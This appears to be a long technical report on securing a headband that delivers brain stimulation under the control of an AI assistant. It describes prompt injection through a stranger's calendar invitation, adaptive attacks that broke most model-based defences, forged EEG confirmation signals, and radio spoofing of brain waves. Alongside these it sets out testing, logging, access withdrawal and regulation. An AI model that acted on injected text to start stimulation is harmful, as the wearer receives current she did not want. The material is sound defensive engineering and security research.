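A wearer whose confirmation fails would naturally try again, but each retry also gives an attacker another chance. If attempts were independent, allowing three at the 10% target would raise the acceptance of genuine commands from 45% to about 84%, and false acceptance from 12% to about 32%.

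The threshold protects the wearer only if the attacker can't alter the confirmation recording. At the 5% target, the false-acceptance rate rose from about 0.05 to 0.998 when Tai let the attacker alter the recording as well. Pairing the command with another person's recording made no difference; the rate was 0.999.

### Limits of the study

*Brain-Prompt Injection* is a single-author preprint, and some of its figures conflict. For example, it attributes the rate of 0.091 to a 1% target in one place and a 5% target in another. The tests used stored recordings, with each confirmation taken from the same day as the command, so they don't show what happens after someone takes the headset off and puts it back on. Everyone recorded was moving their left or right fist or imagining that movement, so the tests also don't measure how often the decoder would wrongly accept a confirmation from someone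 who was resting or thinking about something else.

The result also depends on the attacker's full knowledge of the decoders. In a related test, an attacker who could see only whether each action went ahead succeeded about 7% of the time against a single decoder without extra defences. The attack was also sensitive to timing, and shifting an altered signal by four samples reduced joint success from 1.000 to below 0.2. The study is good evidence that agreement between decoders doesn't prove intent, but weak evidence about how often anyone could carry out a C3 attack on a real headset.

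### Radio signals that imitate brain activity

Attackers may be able to fake brain signals without altering stored data. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) had no access to the EEG equipment's data stream, but sent radio signals that the equipment picked up as brain waves. The attack worked on a research device, an open-source device and a consumer headset. It let the researchers choose letters on a brain-controlled keyboard, crash a drone and make a meditation app report false mental states. Hei and others at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette injected signals into EEG recordings and misled the models that interpreted them.

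These studies weaken the case for using EEG to confirm an EEG command. If the confirming recording comes through the same electrodes as the command, the same transmitter may be able to influence both. Encrypting the link to the phone wouldn't help, because the false signal is already present when the headset measures it. *Brain-Hack* does not show that radio could produce the finely tuned alterations in Tai's C3 tests, though sending entirely false brain waves may need less precision. A breath or eye switch is safer because it uses a different sensor, as long as the maker tests that sensor for interference too.

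An attacker nearby might also interfere with the confirmation check. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes disturbing a device's power supply, or aiming an electromagnetic pulse at the device from up to about a metre away, so that a security check malfunctions. Such an attack could start a session without confirmation, but it would not remove the current-limiting circuit.

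### The headband's confirmation rules

| Action | What the headband requires |
|---|---|
| Stop a session | Nothing; the current starts to ramp down at once |
| Report its status or suggest a session | Nothing |
| Start program 1 or 2 | One press of its button after it plays the message |
| Start a session timed by the calendar | The same press, at the start time |
| Start program 3 or exceed the daily dose | It refuses, whatever the wearer answers |
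| Change the prescription | The separate settings tool and its key |

The wearer has to press the button even when she asked for the session herself, because the firmware can't distinguish her request from a planted one. If she doesn't answer within 15 seconds, no session starts. After a refusal or a missed request, the headband ignores further requests from the assistant for an hour, unless she presses the button first to say that she is ready.

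For a calendar session, the timing of the press matters most. If she approved the session at noon, her approval would not show whether she was driving at 5:10. The Chicago muscle-stimulation system also requests confirmation just before it moves the wearer. With the headband, a request that arrives while she is driving expires.

Stopping must never wait for confirmation, even though this might let a stranger end a session. The same applies to switching a brain stimulator to the clinician's fallback program.

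If a wearer has to use brain signals for both starting and stopping, the start threshold should be strict and the stop threshold lenient, because a false start delivers current that she didn't want, while a false stop cuts her session short. Even at Tai's 10% target, the decoder missed more than half of the genuine commands, so she also needs a carer or another switch that can stop the current.

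## Testing the device and recording what it did

So far the headband's gate, dose counter and confirmation button exist only as a design, and the maker must test whether the built device matches it. The first stage of testing leaves the model out, because a well-behaved model may never send the command that would expose a fault in the gate.

### Replacing the model with the worst commands

The tester replaces the assistant with a short program that has the same key to the headband and sends the most harmful commands it can. A resistor stands in for the wearer's head. A separate meter records the current, because a faulty headband might also misreport its output.

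The gate has so few inputs that the tester can try almost every combination. Suppose the program number is one byte, which allows 256 values, and four other conditions are each yes or no: good contact, a session already running, a recent signal from the app, and a button press. With the dose already used in steps of 0.1 C from 0 to 2.4 C, the number of combinations is:

256 × 2⁴ × 25 = 102,400

At ten a second, checking whether the gate accepts or refuses each one takes under three hours.

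The program then tries sequences of commands. It calls `start_program(2)` hundreds of times, and sends a start just before an old session drops out of the 24-hour window. It also alternates starts and stops for a long time, because the headband returns the unused part of the dose to the wearer's allowance whenever a session ends early. If each stop returned 0.001 C too much, a thousand stops would add 1 C to the allowance.

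The tester runs every test twice. In one run, a switch answers every confirmation request with a press, so only the limits protect the wearer. In the other, nobody presses, and no session should start. The tests also need ordinary sessions that should run, since a gate that refused everything would otherwise pass. Speeding up the headband's timer makes the 24-hour window quicker to test, but one run should last two real days because a faster timer changes the device.

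The last test in this stage bypasses the gate. The tester loads deliberately faulty firmware that requests the highest possible output, and the current-limiting circuit should still hold the current to 2 mA.

### Hostile content in every traced input

The tester runs at least one test for each row of the route table. Before trying to fool any model, the tester can check the isolation by putting a random string of letters in every outside input and searching for it in everything the planner receives. If the string appears there, outside text has reached the planner. This search won't find text that the reader has reworded, so the tester also replaces the reader with a program that returns every answer the reader is allowed to return, including the ones an attacker would choose.

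Attacking the real models is worthwhile only after that, and a fixed list of attacks is a poor way to do it. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tried by using tuned attacks. One of these defences marks the trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wordings succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran an online contest, in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one of the two defences and 178 on the other.

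*AutoDojo* (2026) makes testing adaptive by improving each attack with a small number of queries to a separate language model, which takes far fewer resources than training a model to attack. Across ten defences, its attacks were considerably more successful when the user's request was vague. The headband's tester should therefore try vague requests such as "my usual session" and "whatever the clinic suggests" as well as specific ones such as "start program 1".

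*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) has a design worth copying. It runs the same tasks under three conditions: standard attacks without the defence, standard attacks with it, and attacks tuned to defeat it. The defence is mostly fixed rules, so the tuned attacks target its one model-based part, a language model that writes the rules. On the headband, the equivalent targets are the reader and the planner.

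The test attacker should also know how the defence works, since real attackers can experiment on their own headbands. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives its attacker a description of the defence and a list of the calls it blocked. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also tries attacks tuned on a different agent, much as someone might practise on another product that uses the same model. When a defence raises alarms, that benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. A stimulator needs a stricter rule, since an alarm doesn't help if the current starts anyway.

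The maker should expect the models to fail at some point. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups that were meant to keep secrets, using an attacker that learned from the defender's responses over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while an ordinary code check on the model's output let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. The headband's results should therefore count both the unwanted commands that the planner proposed and those that produced a current. The first count will probably be above zero, but a single case in the second means the device has failed.

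A good score can also be accidental, because a run looks safe if the app failed to load the calendar and the attack never reached the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for examining the whole record of a run, partly because signs of unsafe behaviour often appear in a model's reasoning before it acts.

### Faults in the middle of a session

The next tests need no attacker. Each one interrupts or follows a session of program 2.

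| Fault | How the tester causes it | What the headband should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Switches off the phone | Start the ramp after three missed signals and reach zero within 33 seconds |
| Restart | Cuts the power at random moments, including while the headband is saving the dose | Stay off, and count the full 1.2 C as used |
| Clock change | Moves the phone's clock a day forward, a day back and across time zones | Keep the same dose total |
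| Repeated message | Records a valid start message and sends it again later | Refuse it |

After a restart, the headband can't determine how much of the session it delivered, so it has to keep the whole reserved charge in the total. If its timer stops when the battery is flat, the headband should likewise count that time as zero.

The headband can reject repeated messages by requiring each message to carry a number that it accepts only once. If restarting the headband erases its record of used numbers, it will accept an old message again. Testing restarts and repeats separately would not reveal this, so the tester should also try the faults in pairs, which adds only six tests.

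If a patient depends on an implant, the tester should instead find it running the clinician's fallback program after a lost connection or a restart.

### Searching for unsafe stimulation automatically

Hand-written tests cover only the failures that someone has thought of. *Fuzzing the brain*, a preprint from December 2025 that passed peer review in early 2026, looks for the rest with fuzzing, a software-testing method that repeatedly alters inputs and records which ones cause a failure. The researchers used simulations to test neural networks that turn a camera image into stimulation for blind people. One group of networks controls 225 electrodes on the retina, and the other controls 60 electrodes in the visual cortex.

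For each electrode *i*, the retinal networks choose a pulse frequency *f*ᵢ in hertz, a duration *p*ᵢ in milliseconds for each half of the pulse, and a current *a*ᵢ. The cortical networks choose only the current. An output is safe if it satisfies four inequalities:

| Limit | Inequality | Retinal value | Cortical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse timing | 2*p*ᵢ − 1000/*f*ᵢ ≤ 0 | Depends on *f*ᵢ | Depends on *f*ᵢ |
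| Charge per electrode | *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − ε₁ ≤ 0 | ε₁ = 0.628 µC | ε₁ = 0.0204 µC |
| Total current | Σ*a*ᵢ − ε₂ ≤ 0 | ε₂ = 6 mA | ε₂ = 3.6 mA |
| Active electrodes | (number with *a*ᵢ > 0) − ε₃ ≤ 0 | ε₃ = 100 | ε₃ = 30 |

The timing rule requires both halves of a pulse to finish before the next pulse begins. At 100 Hz, a pulse begins every 10 milliseconds, so each half can last at most 5. The rules for charge and total current catch different errors. If 100 retinal electrodes each deliver 0.07 mA for 1 millisecond, each carries 0.07 µC, far below its limit, but together they draw 7 mA, more than the array's limit.

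The search starts with a small set of images and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an image from the set, with lower odds for images it has already used often.
2. Make ten altered copies, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening the image.
3. Run each copy through the network and record it if the output breaks a limit.
4. Add the copy to the set if it made the network do something new.

The researchers compared 11 strategies, which differ mainly in what they count as new, and gave each the same computing time. One of the two best divides each quantity by its limit and sorts the results into bands, such as 80% to 90% of the permitted charge on electrode 12. It keeps any image that reaches a new band, which pushes the search towards the limits and past them. The other sorts the raw frequencies, durations and currents into bands and also keeps images that reach new ones.

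The paper's text gives a score for each strategy instead of raw counts. The score averages the number of violations and their variety, each rescaled to run from about 0 to 1. The ranges below come from three runs in which the researchers lowered one limit by 10%. The ranking was the same with the original limits.

| What the search keeps | Retinal score | Cortical score |
|---|---|---|
| Images that reach a new fraction of a limit | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–0.94 |
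| Images that produce a new range of output | 0.81–0.83 | 0.93–1.01 |
| Every altered image | Not given | 0.90–0.93 |
| Nothing (random images only) | 0.49–0.50 | Not given |
| Images that activate new parts of the network | 0.32 | 0.40–0.41 |

The guided search had a clear advantage on the retinal networks, but keeping every image did almost as well on the cortical ones.

The score includes variety because a raw count can be misleading. One strategy made small changes to whichever image had already caused the most violations. It found by far the most violations, with a rescaled count of 1.60 on the retinal networks and 2.80 on the cortical ones, but they were mostly the same failure repeated, and its variety scores were −0.78 and −0.94.

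The most useful result for a device maker is that the search found images that made the retinal network break the timing rule, even though none of 10,000 normal test images did. A developer who ran only the normal tests could have concluded that the network would never break the rule.

### What safety penalties in training changed

Developers can also penalise a network during training for producing long or rapid pulses. The researchers used the search to compare several versions of the retinal network. The error column measures how far the predicted image is from the intended one, so lower is better.

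| Version | Violations compared with the standard version | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 0.0625 |
| Penalty on pulse duration | Fewer for charge, more for total current | 0.0703 |
| Penalty on frequency | Fewer overall | 0.0537 |
| Both penalties | Fewer for timing, more for charge | 0.0592 |
| Hard cap on frequency | Largest drop for timing | 0.0628 |

The frequency penalty improved safety and image quality, but some other changes replaced one kind of violation with another. An earlier network trained on less data broke the timing and charge limits more than 500,000 times. In the cortical networks, two changes to training reduced the number of outputs with too many active electrodes, but every version still produced some violations.

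The cortical networks also show how a cap can fail if it is set too high. When an electrode in the standard version exceeded its charge limit of 20.4 nC, it was most often at 21.76 nC, the highest value the network allowed and about 7% above the limit. The clinical effect of such a small excess is unknown.

Makers of implants usually rely on firmware to clip, rescale or drop unsafe stimulation. *Fuzzing the brain* points out that this protects the patient but hides whether the model behaved safely, so developers lack the information they need to improve it. The headband has the same problem. If its planner requests program 3 forty times a day and the gate blocks every request, the wearer notices nothing. The maker therefore has to record what the planner proposed as well as what the headband did.

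The method carries over to language models, although these networks take in pictures and output numbers, and the alterations were random rather than chosen by an attacker. It needs no access to the inside of a model, only inputs that a program can alter and outputs that a program can compare with physical limits. For the headband, the program would alter the wording and order of requests, messages and calendar entries, and keep any conversation that brought the day's dose to a new level or made the gate refuse for a new reason.

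The paper notes that the alterations may have to change when a series of stimulations causes the harm. Most of the headband's dangerous cases involve such a series, so altering one message at a time would miss them.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the maker runs 3,000 random trials of the whole system and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

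*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The maker can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This bound comes from the 3/*n* rule, which also gave the bound on serious harm from scalp stimulation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons when there are more than 30 cases, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high, since 10,000 wearers who each make two requests a day would have 20 failures a day. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.16%. After the maker fixes the fault, the count of trials has to restart from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different device.

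The bound also applies only to independent trials whose inputs are drawn in the same way as those in the test. Sending 30 messages 100 times each makes 3,000 trials but gives little evidence about how the device would handle a 31st message. The retinal network passed 10,000 ordinary images without a timing violation, which puts the rate below 0.03% for images like these, yet a deliberate search found violations. Attackers also search deliberately, so the bound doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

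The same caution applies to the output check that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Dividing 3 by 15,000 gives 0.02%, but the attacks were not a random sample, because the attacker wrote many of them in response to earlier failures. For the headband's gate, the 102,400 combinations are better evidence, because they cover almost every individual command that anyone could send.

### What the log has to hold

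No test covers everything, so the maker also needs to be able to work out what happened after a wearer reports an unwanted session. The log should hold:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The content the models received, with its source | Could a stranger have influenced the session? |
| The proposed command, with the versions of the model and the app | Which part of the system asked for it? |
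| The gate's decision and the first check that failed | Did the limits work? |
| The confirmation message and the time of the press | Did somebody approve this session? |
| The measured current and the total charge | What did the wearer receive? |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend also recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it, which for the headband means the dose total, the contact reading and the prescription. They would keep the model's written reasoning too, although they warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its output.

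*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Tai proves a version of this for brain-controlled agents, showing that a successful attack and a harmless run can produce identical records if the log omits either the source of the text or the final action.

The app and the headband should keep separate logs. The app's log contains the content and the proposed command, but an attacker who controls the phone could edit it. The headband's firmware records the gate's decision, the press and the current, and stores them in memory that the phone can read but not change. Each command should have the same number in both logs so that entries can be matched, because the clocks may disagree.

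### The privacy cost and how long to keep records

A complete log contains the wearer's messages, her calendar, the times of her treatment and the words of people who never agreed to be recorded. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs, and that developers keep the full version for a limited period, which they can extend if an investigation needs more time. They give the example of Anthropic, whose retention period is 30 days by default and up to two years when the company detects a breach of its rules.

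Keeping records for only thirty days would be too short to trace the attack on the headband's original design. The stranger's invitation arrived in March, and the session that relied on it took place in May. By then, the app would have deleted the record of where the false preference came from. The app should therefore keep the source of every saved note for as long as it keeps the note.

The full text of the messages can stay encrypted on the wearer's phone, while the maker receives only the gate's decisions and a keyed fingerprint of each message, which is a number calculated from the text with a secret key. After an incident, the wearer can choose to hand over the text, and an investigator can check it against the fingerprint to see whether it is what the model received. If she has already deleted the message, the investigator has only the fingerprint and may never find the cause.

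Some model suppliers agree to store nothing for approved customers. This is better for privacy, but it leaves the device maker's log as the only one. If the wearer confirms sessions with brain signals, the maker also has to decide whether to keep the recordings or only the decoded answers. The answers take up less space and reveal less about her, but they can't show whether someone altered the signal.

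### Withdrawing write access from devices in use

If the log shows that something is wrong, the maker must be able to stop the assistant from starting sessions on headbands already sold. The headband itself has to block these sessions, because if the maker only removes the feature from the next version of the app, some wearers won't update, and an attacker could keep using the old version.

Giving the headband a signed permission that expires is safer than relying on a broadcast message to switch the feature off, because an offline phone won't receive the signed broadcast and a phone under an attacker's control could block it. If each permission lasts seven days by the headband's own timer and the app fetches a new one every day, the maker can withdraw access by no longer issuing permissions. Within a week, every headband will reject the assistant's commands, including headbands the maker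 could not contact. The maker can still send the broadcast to reach most of them sooner.

The permission should name the version of the model that the maker tested. If the supplier replaces that version, the assistant can only suggest sessions until the maker has repeated the tests with the new one.

Withdrawing the assistant's permission should affect only the assistant. The wearer can still start her prescribed programs with the button on the headband, and the stop command always works. If the maker's server fails for more than a week, wearers lose the convenience of the assistant but can continue their treatment. An implant should likewise continue the clinician's program when the assistant's permission expires.

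The maker should decide before the first sale what will make it withdraw access, because once something goes wrong it will have reasons to wait. One session that ran without a press, or one measured current above 2 mA, should be enough. A sudden rise in refused commands is weaker evidence, so the maker should investigate before withdrawing access. It should restore access only after it has found the cause and repeated the tests, starting with the program that sends the worst commands.

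## Which standards and rules apply, and what they leave out

How the law classifies the headband determines whether its maker must show the device's limits, logs and test results to a regulator before the first sale, or may never have to show them to anyone. The classification depends heavily on what the maker claims the headband does.

### Classifying the headband in the United States

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, or "to affect the structure or any function of the body". A current meant to make someone more alert affects a function of the body, so the headband is a device even if its packaging never mentions an illness.

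The FDA chooses not to check some products of this kind. Its January policy, *General Wellness* (2026), limits this to low-risk products whose makers claim only general benefits, such as better concentration, relaxation or sleep. Implants, products that pierce the skin, and technologies that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls never count as low-risk.

The headband could meet the first condition but not the second. The FDA's examples of products that are not low-risk include a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory. The agency's reason is the danger of electrical stimulation, so advertising the headband for focus instead of memory would hardly help. In the same policy, the FDA recommends checking whether it already regulates similar products. It regulates powered muscle stimulators, so a commercial version of Human Operator would probably not qualify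 either.

The part of the app that reads the calendar would not be a medical device on its own. Separate FDA guidance covers products that mix regulated and unregulated functions, and it allows the agency to examine how one affects the other. Reviewers should do so here, because text from a stranger can enter through the unregulated calendar function and affect the current that the regulated function delivers.

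### Classifying it in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also covers a short list of products with no medical purpose, including equipment that sends currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. In December 2022 the European Commission (2022) raised the risk class of several of these products. It put equipment that destroys fat tissue in class IIb and non-medical brain stimulators in class III, the highest. *The new regulation of non-medical neurotechnologies in the European Union* (2024), a legal overview, notes that the rules for these stimulators passed "without much attention". The rules require certification before sale, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, would have to approve the headband.

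The evidence for class III is disputed. A neuroscience company complained that only five of the Commission's sources dealt with brain stimulation and that the newest dated from 2018. The European Ombudsman found in her *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* that the Commission had not checked whether the sources represented the latest research. She proposed that it do so and correct the classification if necessary, but did not judge whether class III was right. Three respondents to the Commission's consultation objected that equipment sold for wellness would be in a higher class than the same equipment sold for treatment.

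Muscle stimulators are not on the MDR's list, so a sleeve that moves the wearer's fingers and is sold as a piano tutor would fall under general product safety law, probably without any independent assessment. Yet the sleeve can injure someone who is holding a knife, while the headband's realistic worst case is a burn, so the legal class is a poor substitute for the worst-case analysis.

The list is unlikely to change soon. According to Casus Consulting, the Commission said in spring 2026 that it planned no changes until lawmakers adopted a wider revision of the device rules.

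| Category | Example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | The headband in the US; a brain implant anywhere | The FDA, or a notified body in the EU |
| Non-medical product under the MDR | The headband in the EU, sold for focus | A notified body |
| Low-risk wellness product | An app that plays relaxing music | Nobody before sale in the US |
| Consumer electronics | A robot, an oven, or a muscle stimulator sold in the EU without medical claims | Mostly the maker, under product safety law |
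| Research prototype | A stimulator tested on volunteers | An ethics board, and the regulator too if the risk is significant |

### Risk management and electrical safety

Device laws mostly set goals and leave the engineering to technical standards. In the EU, a maker that follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has listed in the Official Journal, can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. DQS, a certification company, reports that the Commission updated its list on 17 June 2026, with changes that included medical electrical equipment. The editions named below were in use in 2025, and a maker should check for newer ones before starting, since the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has been revising its software standard.

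ISO 14971 (2019) requires the maker to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, verify that the controls work, and keep collecting information after sale. It ranks safe design first among the controls, then protective measures, then warnings. On the headband, the current-limiting circuit is safe design, the command gate is a protective measure, and a line in the manual telling wearers not to accept invitations from strangers is a warning.

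The standard lets each maker decide how much risk is acceptable. One maker could assume that attackers will succeed and keep the model away from the electrodes, while another could estimate that attacks are rare, give the model free control, and claim to have followed the same process. A reviewer therefore has to read the assumptions behind the probability estimates as well as the final risk table.

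IEC 60601-1 (2005, amended in 2012 and 2020) covers the basic safety of medical electrical equipment. It requires a device to stay safe when any single protection fails, so if the headband's firmware requests 20 mA, something else must still limit the current. This rule works well for worn-out parts and programming errors, but it is weaker against an attacker, who can look for two failures that are harmless separately and cause them together. Implants have their own series, ISO 14708.

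IEC 60601-1-10 (2007, amended in 2013 and 2020) adds rules for physiologic closed-loop controllers, such as an insulin pump that adjusts the dose to keep a glucose reading near a target. The maker must show that the controller remains stable and that the device responds safely when the sensor fails. The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices addresses similar issues, including a fallback mode that takes over when automatic control can't continue.

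These documents would not apply to the headband as designed, because a calendar is not a measurement of the body. They would become relevant if the assistant adjusted the current to the wearer's heart rate. Even then, they would not cover a planted message that makes the assistant choose the wrong target heart rate, because the controller can pass every stability test and still bring the wearer smoothly to that target.

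### Software and security standards

IEC 62304 (2006, amended in 2015) governs the development of medical device software. It classifies software by the harm a failure could cause, from class A (no injury) to class C (death or serious injury). When assigning the class, the maker must assume that the software will fail, similar to the assumption made about the model in the worst-case analysis. Protections outside the software, such as a current-limiting circuit, can lower the class.

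The standard comes closest to requiring isolation in its rule on segregation. For class C software, the maker must identify which parts need to be separate to control risk and show that the separation works, for example by running them on different processors. That clause doesn't apply to class B software, but a maker that wants to give the calendar reader a lower class than the rest of the system must still explain how it keeps that component separate.

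A rented language model would count as software of unknown provenance, the standard's term for a component that the maker did not develop under its rules. The maker has to state what it needs the component to do, record the version, and review the supplier's published list of faults. These duties suit a database engine better than a language model, which has no complete list of faults because nobody knows every sentence that could mislead it. A supplier may also update a hosted model without changing its name, so the maker's contract should guarantee a fixed version and notice of any changes to the model.

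IEC 81001-5-1 (2021) covers security throughout the life of health software. It requires a threat model, security requirements, testing that includes attempts to break in, and a process for handling vulnerabilities after sale. The route table from the trace can be the core of that threat model. Without the table, a team could easily mark the calendar as trusted, because the app fetches it over an encrypted connection from the wearer's own account.

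IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 62443-3-2 (2020), on system design, has engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and list the connections between zones, called conduits. Each zone gets a target level from 1 to 4 based on the threats it must withstand, from accidental misuse to well-funded specialists. The headband's maker could put the reader, the planner and the firmware in separate zones.

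The usual checks on a conduit cover who may use it and whether anyone can alter the data on the way. A stranger's sentence can pass both checks if the reader, which is allowed to use the conduit, sends it to the planner unaltered. The maker also has to check the content itself, for example by allowing only a program number. Security levels also depend on the attacker's skill and resources, but an attack through a calendar needs little more than a laptop and an email address. A maker could underestimate the danger if it assigns a low level because its product is unlikely to attract specialists.

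### The FDA's cybersecurity duties

Schroder and colleagues note that the FDA's cybersecurity recommendations were not binding until 2022, when Congress required makers to submit security information with applications for new devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now sets out these duties. They apply to any "cyber device", defined as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a Bluetooth connection as the ability to connect to the internet, so the headband would be covered.

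The maker must:

- have a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, and to disclose them
- have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates
- supply a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software components in the product

The phrase "related systems" can extend these duties to the phone app and the maker's servers. But they work best for flaws that an update can remove. The maker can patch a bug in the headband's Bluetooth code within weeks, but has no such patch for prompt injection. A bill of materials is also limited, since it lists the software in the product but not the people who can write what that software reads.

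### The EU's device rules and the AI Act

The MDR refers to "IT security" and never uses the word "cybersecurity", according to the software company ICS. Makers have relied on separate official guidance for the details. In December 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment that would require makers to provide more specific security information. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes that the amendment would mention cybersecurity expressly, but that Parliament and the Council could still revise it.

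The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the Act and, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives 2 August 2028 as the new compliance date for high-risk AI in products, including most medical devices that use AI. The Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act, but Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that lawmakers rejected this in May 2026. The Commission may still limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and it has to specify those cases by August 2027.

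Under European Union rules, an AI system in a product is high-risk if the product needs independent assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a "safety component" of it. A class III headband needs the assessment, so the assistant's status depends on the second condition. Under the new wording, AI whose failure would endanger health is a safety component, even if its purpose is convenience. Other AI is not a safety component if it is used only for convenience or to assist the user in ways unrelated to safety.

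A maker would probably argue that the assistant is a convenience. That argument should fail for the original headband, because a faulty assistant could start one session after another. It is much stronger for the redesigned headband, where the assistant can at worst start a mild session the wearer didn't want. Makers therefore have a legal incentive to put the limits below the model.

A model that obeys a planted instruction may not have failed, since its developers trained it to follow instructions. A regulator could still reasonably call it a failure because of the effect on the wearer. If the assistant is high-risk, the Act's cybersecurity article requires suitable measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Of these binding rules, this article comes closest to addressing prompt injection, but it does not require the maker to separate content from commands.

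Household robots will be regulated differently because the Omnibus moves machinery out of the main part of the Act. The Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules that will apply by 2 August 2028.

### Guidance for power stations and water plants

The official advice closest to the headband's design was written for operators of critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025. It concerns operational technology, meaning the systems that control physical equipment, and explicitly covers language models and AI agents.

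CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists prompt injection among the risks and warns that attackers could manipulate AI to bypass safety measures. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Several of its recommendations would suit a device on the body:

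| Recommendation for a plant | Equivalent on the headband |
|---|---|
| Push data out of the control network, so that the AI needs no standing access to it | The headband reports its status, but the content assistant can't connect to it |
| Limit active control by AI unless a person is involved | The wearer presses a button before each session |
| Return to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI fails | The headband's own button starts and stops the prescribed programs |
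| Let the operator switch off AI features | The wearer can use the headband without the assistant |
| Have suppliers report signs that their AI can take inappropriate actions | The model's supplier tells the maker about newly discovered attacks |

The guidance uses the Purdue model, which arranges a plant in layers from sensors and actuators at the bottom to business software at the top. Language models typically belong in the top layers, where they may analyse data exported from below. The headband's original assistant broke this pattern because it both read email, a business task, and set a current, a task for a controller near the bottom.

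CISA's advice is voluntary and meant for critical infrastructure, which does not include a headband. A plant also has trained operators on duty, whereas a person wearing a headband may be asleep. Still, a reviewer could cite the advice as evidence that nine government agencies consider direct control by a language model unsafe without other protection.

### What the BCI security analysis recommends

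Schroder and colleagues wrote about brain implants. They imagined a typical patient with a modern wireless implant, whose most likely attacker is a low-skilled opportunist. They sorted the threats by the access an attacker needs, using the four categories of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for rating software flaws: touching the device, connecting to it directly, sharing its local network, or reaching it through the internet. They gave physical access less attention because the implant is inside the body.

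Their four main recommendations address real weaknesses. They cite a survey in which seven of eight designs had no encryption, although the survey is from 2020 and includes research chips as well as commercial products. The table compares the recommendations with the calendar attack on the headband's original design.

| Recommendation | What the maker would do | Effect on the planted invitation |
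|---|---|---|
| Secure updates | Deliver updates without surgery and check them at download, transfer and installation | None, because the attacker changes no software |
| Authentication and authorisation | Require a login, and separate permission to read from permission to change settings | A login alone does nothing, but a read-only login for the content assistant would stop the attack |
| Fewer connections | Let the patient switch off the network link and remove trusted devices | Helps only while the link is off |
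| Encryption | Encrypt data that leaves the brain | None, because the invitation arrives over an encrypted link |

The threat model covers changes to settings made without the patient's or clinician's permission, but it assumes that the attacker defeats a login or intercepts a signal. The calendar attack requires neither, because an authorised app sends a valid command on a stranger's behalf.

Separate read and write permissions are therefore the most useful recommendation for this problem, but developers cannot assume they will be available. *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity* cites earlier work which found that most programming interfaces for brain-computer interfaces gave applications complete access to the recorded data.

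Schroder and colleagues add a fifth set of suggestions, on attacks against AI. They suggest that makers train their models against hostile inputs, stop automatic decisions when they detect one, and let users choose which inputs the device accepts. The last suggestion could protect the headband, because a wearer could exclude her calendar. But Schroder and colleagues are concerned with altered brain signals and stimuli, not text. They call attacks on AI the primary risk for now, yet their table of risks has no row for these attacks.

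### Which failure each rule addresses

| Design failure | Closest rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One fault lets the current exceed its limit | IEC 60601-1 | An attacker may cause several faults together |
| Permitted sessions add up to a harmful dose | ISO 14971 | The maker has to think of the sequence and choose the limit |
| Reading and control share one program | IEC 62304 and IEC 62443 | The segregation clause binds only class C, and IEC 62443 is for industry |
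| A stranger's device connects to the headband | Section 524B and IEC 81001-5-1 | A trusted app can still act on a stranger's text |
| A stranger's text determines a command | The AI Act's cybersecurity article, if the assistant is high-risk | The article doesn't require isolation |
| The device has no suitable safe state | IEC 60601-1-10 and the FDA's closed-loop guidance | Devices that don't respond to body measurements fall outside both |
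| The wearer approves a message that the model wrote | The AI Act's human oversight duty, if the assistant is high-risk | The duty doesn't settle who writes the message |
| The supplier changes the model | IEC 62304 | The maker may not learn of the change |

None of these rules expressly covers natural-language content that reaches a control interface. The closest guidance is a CISA document that covers language models, prompt injection and physical control together, but it is not binding and treats prompt injection as one of many risks.

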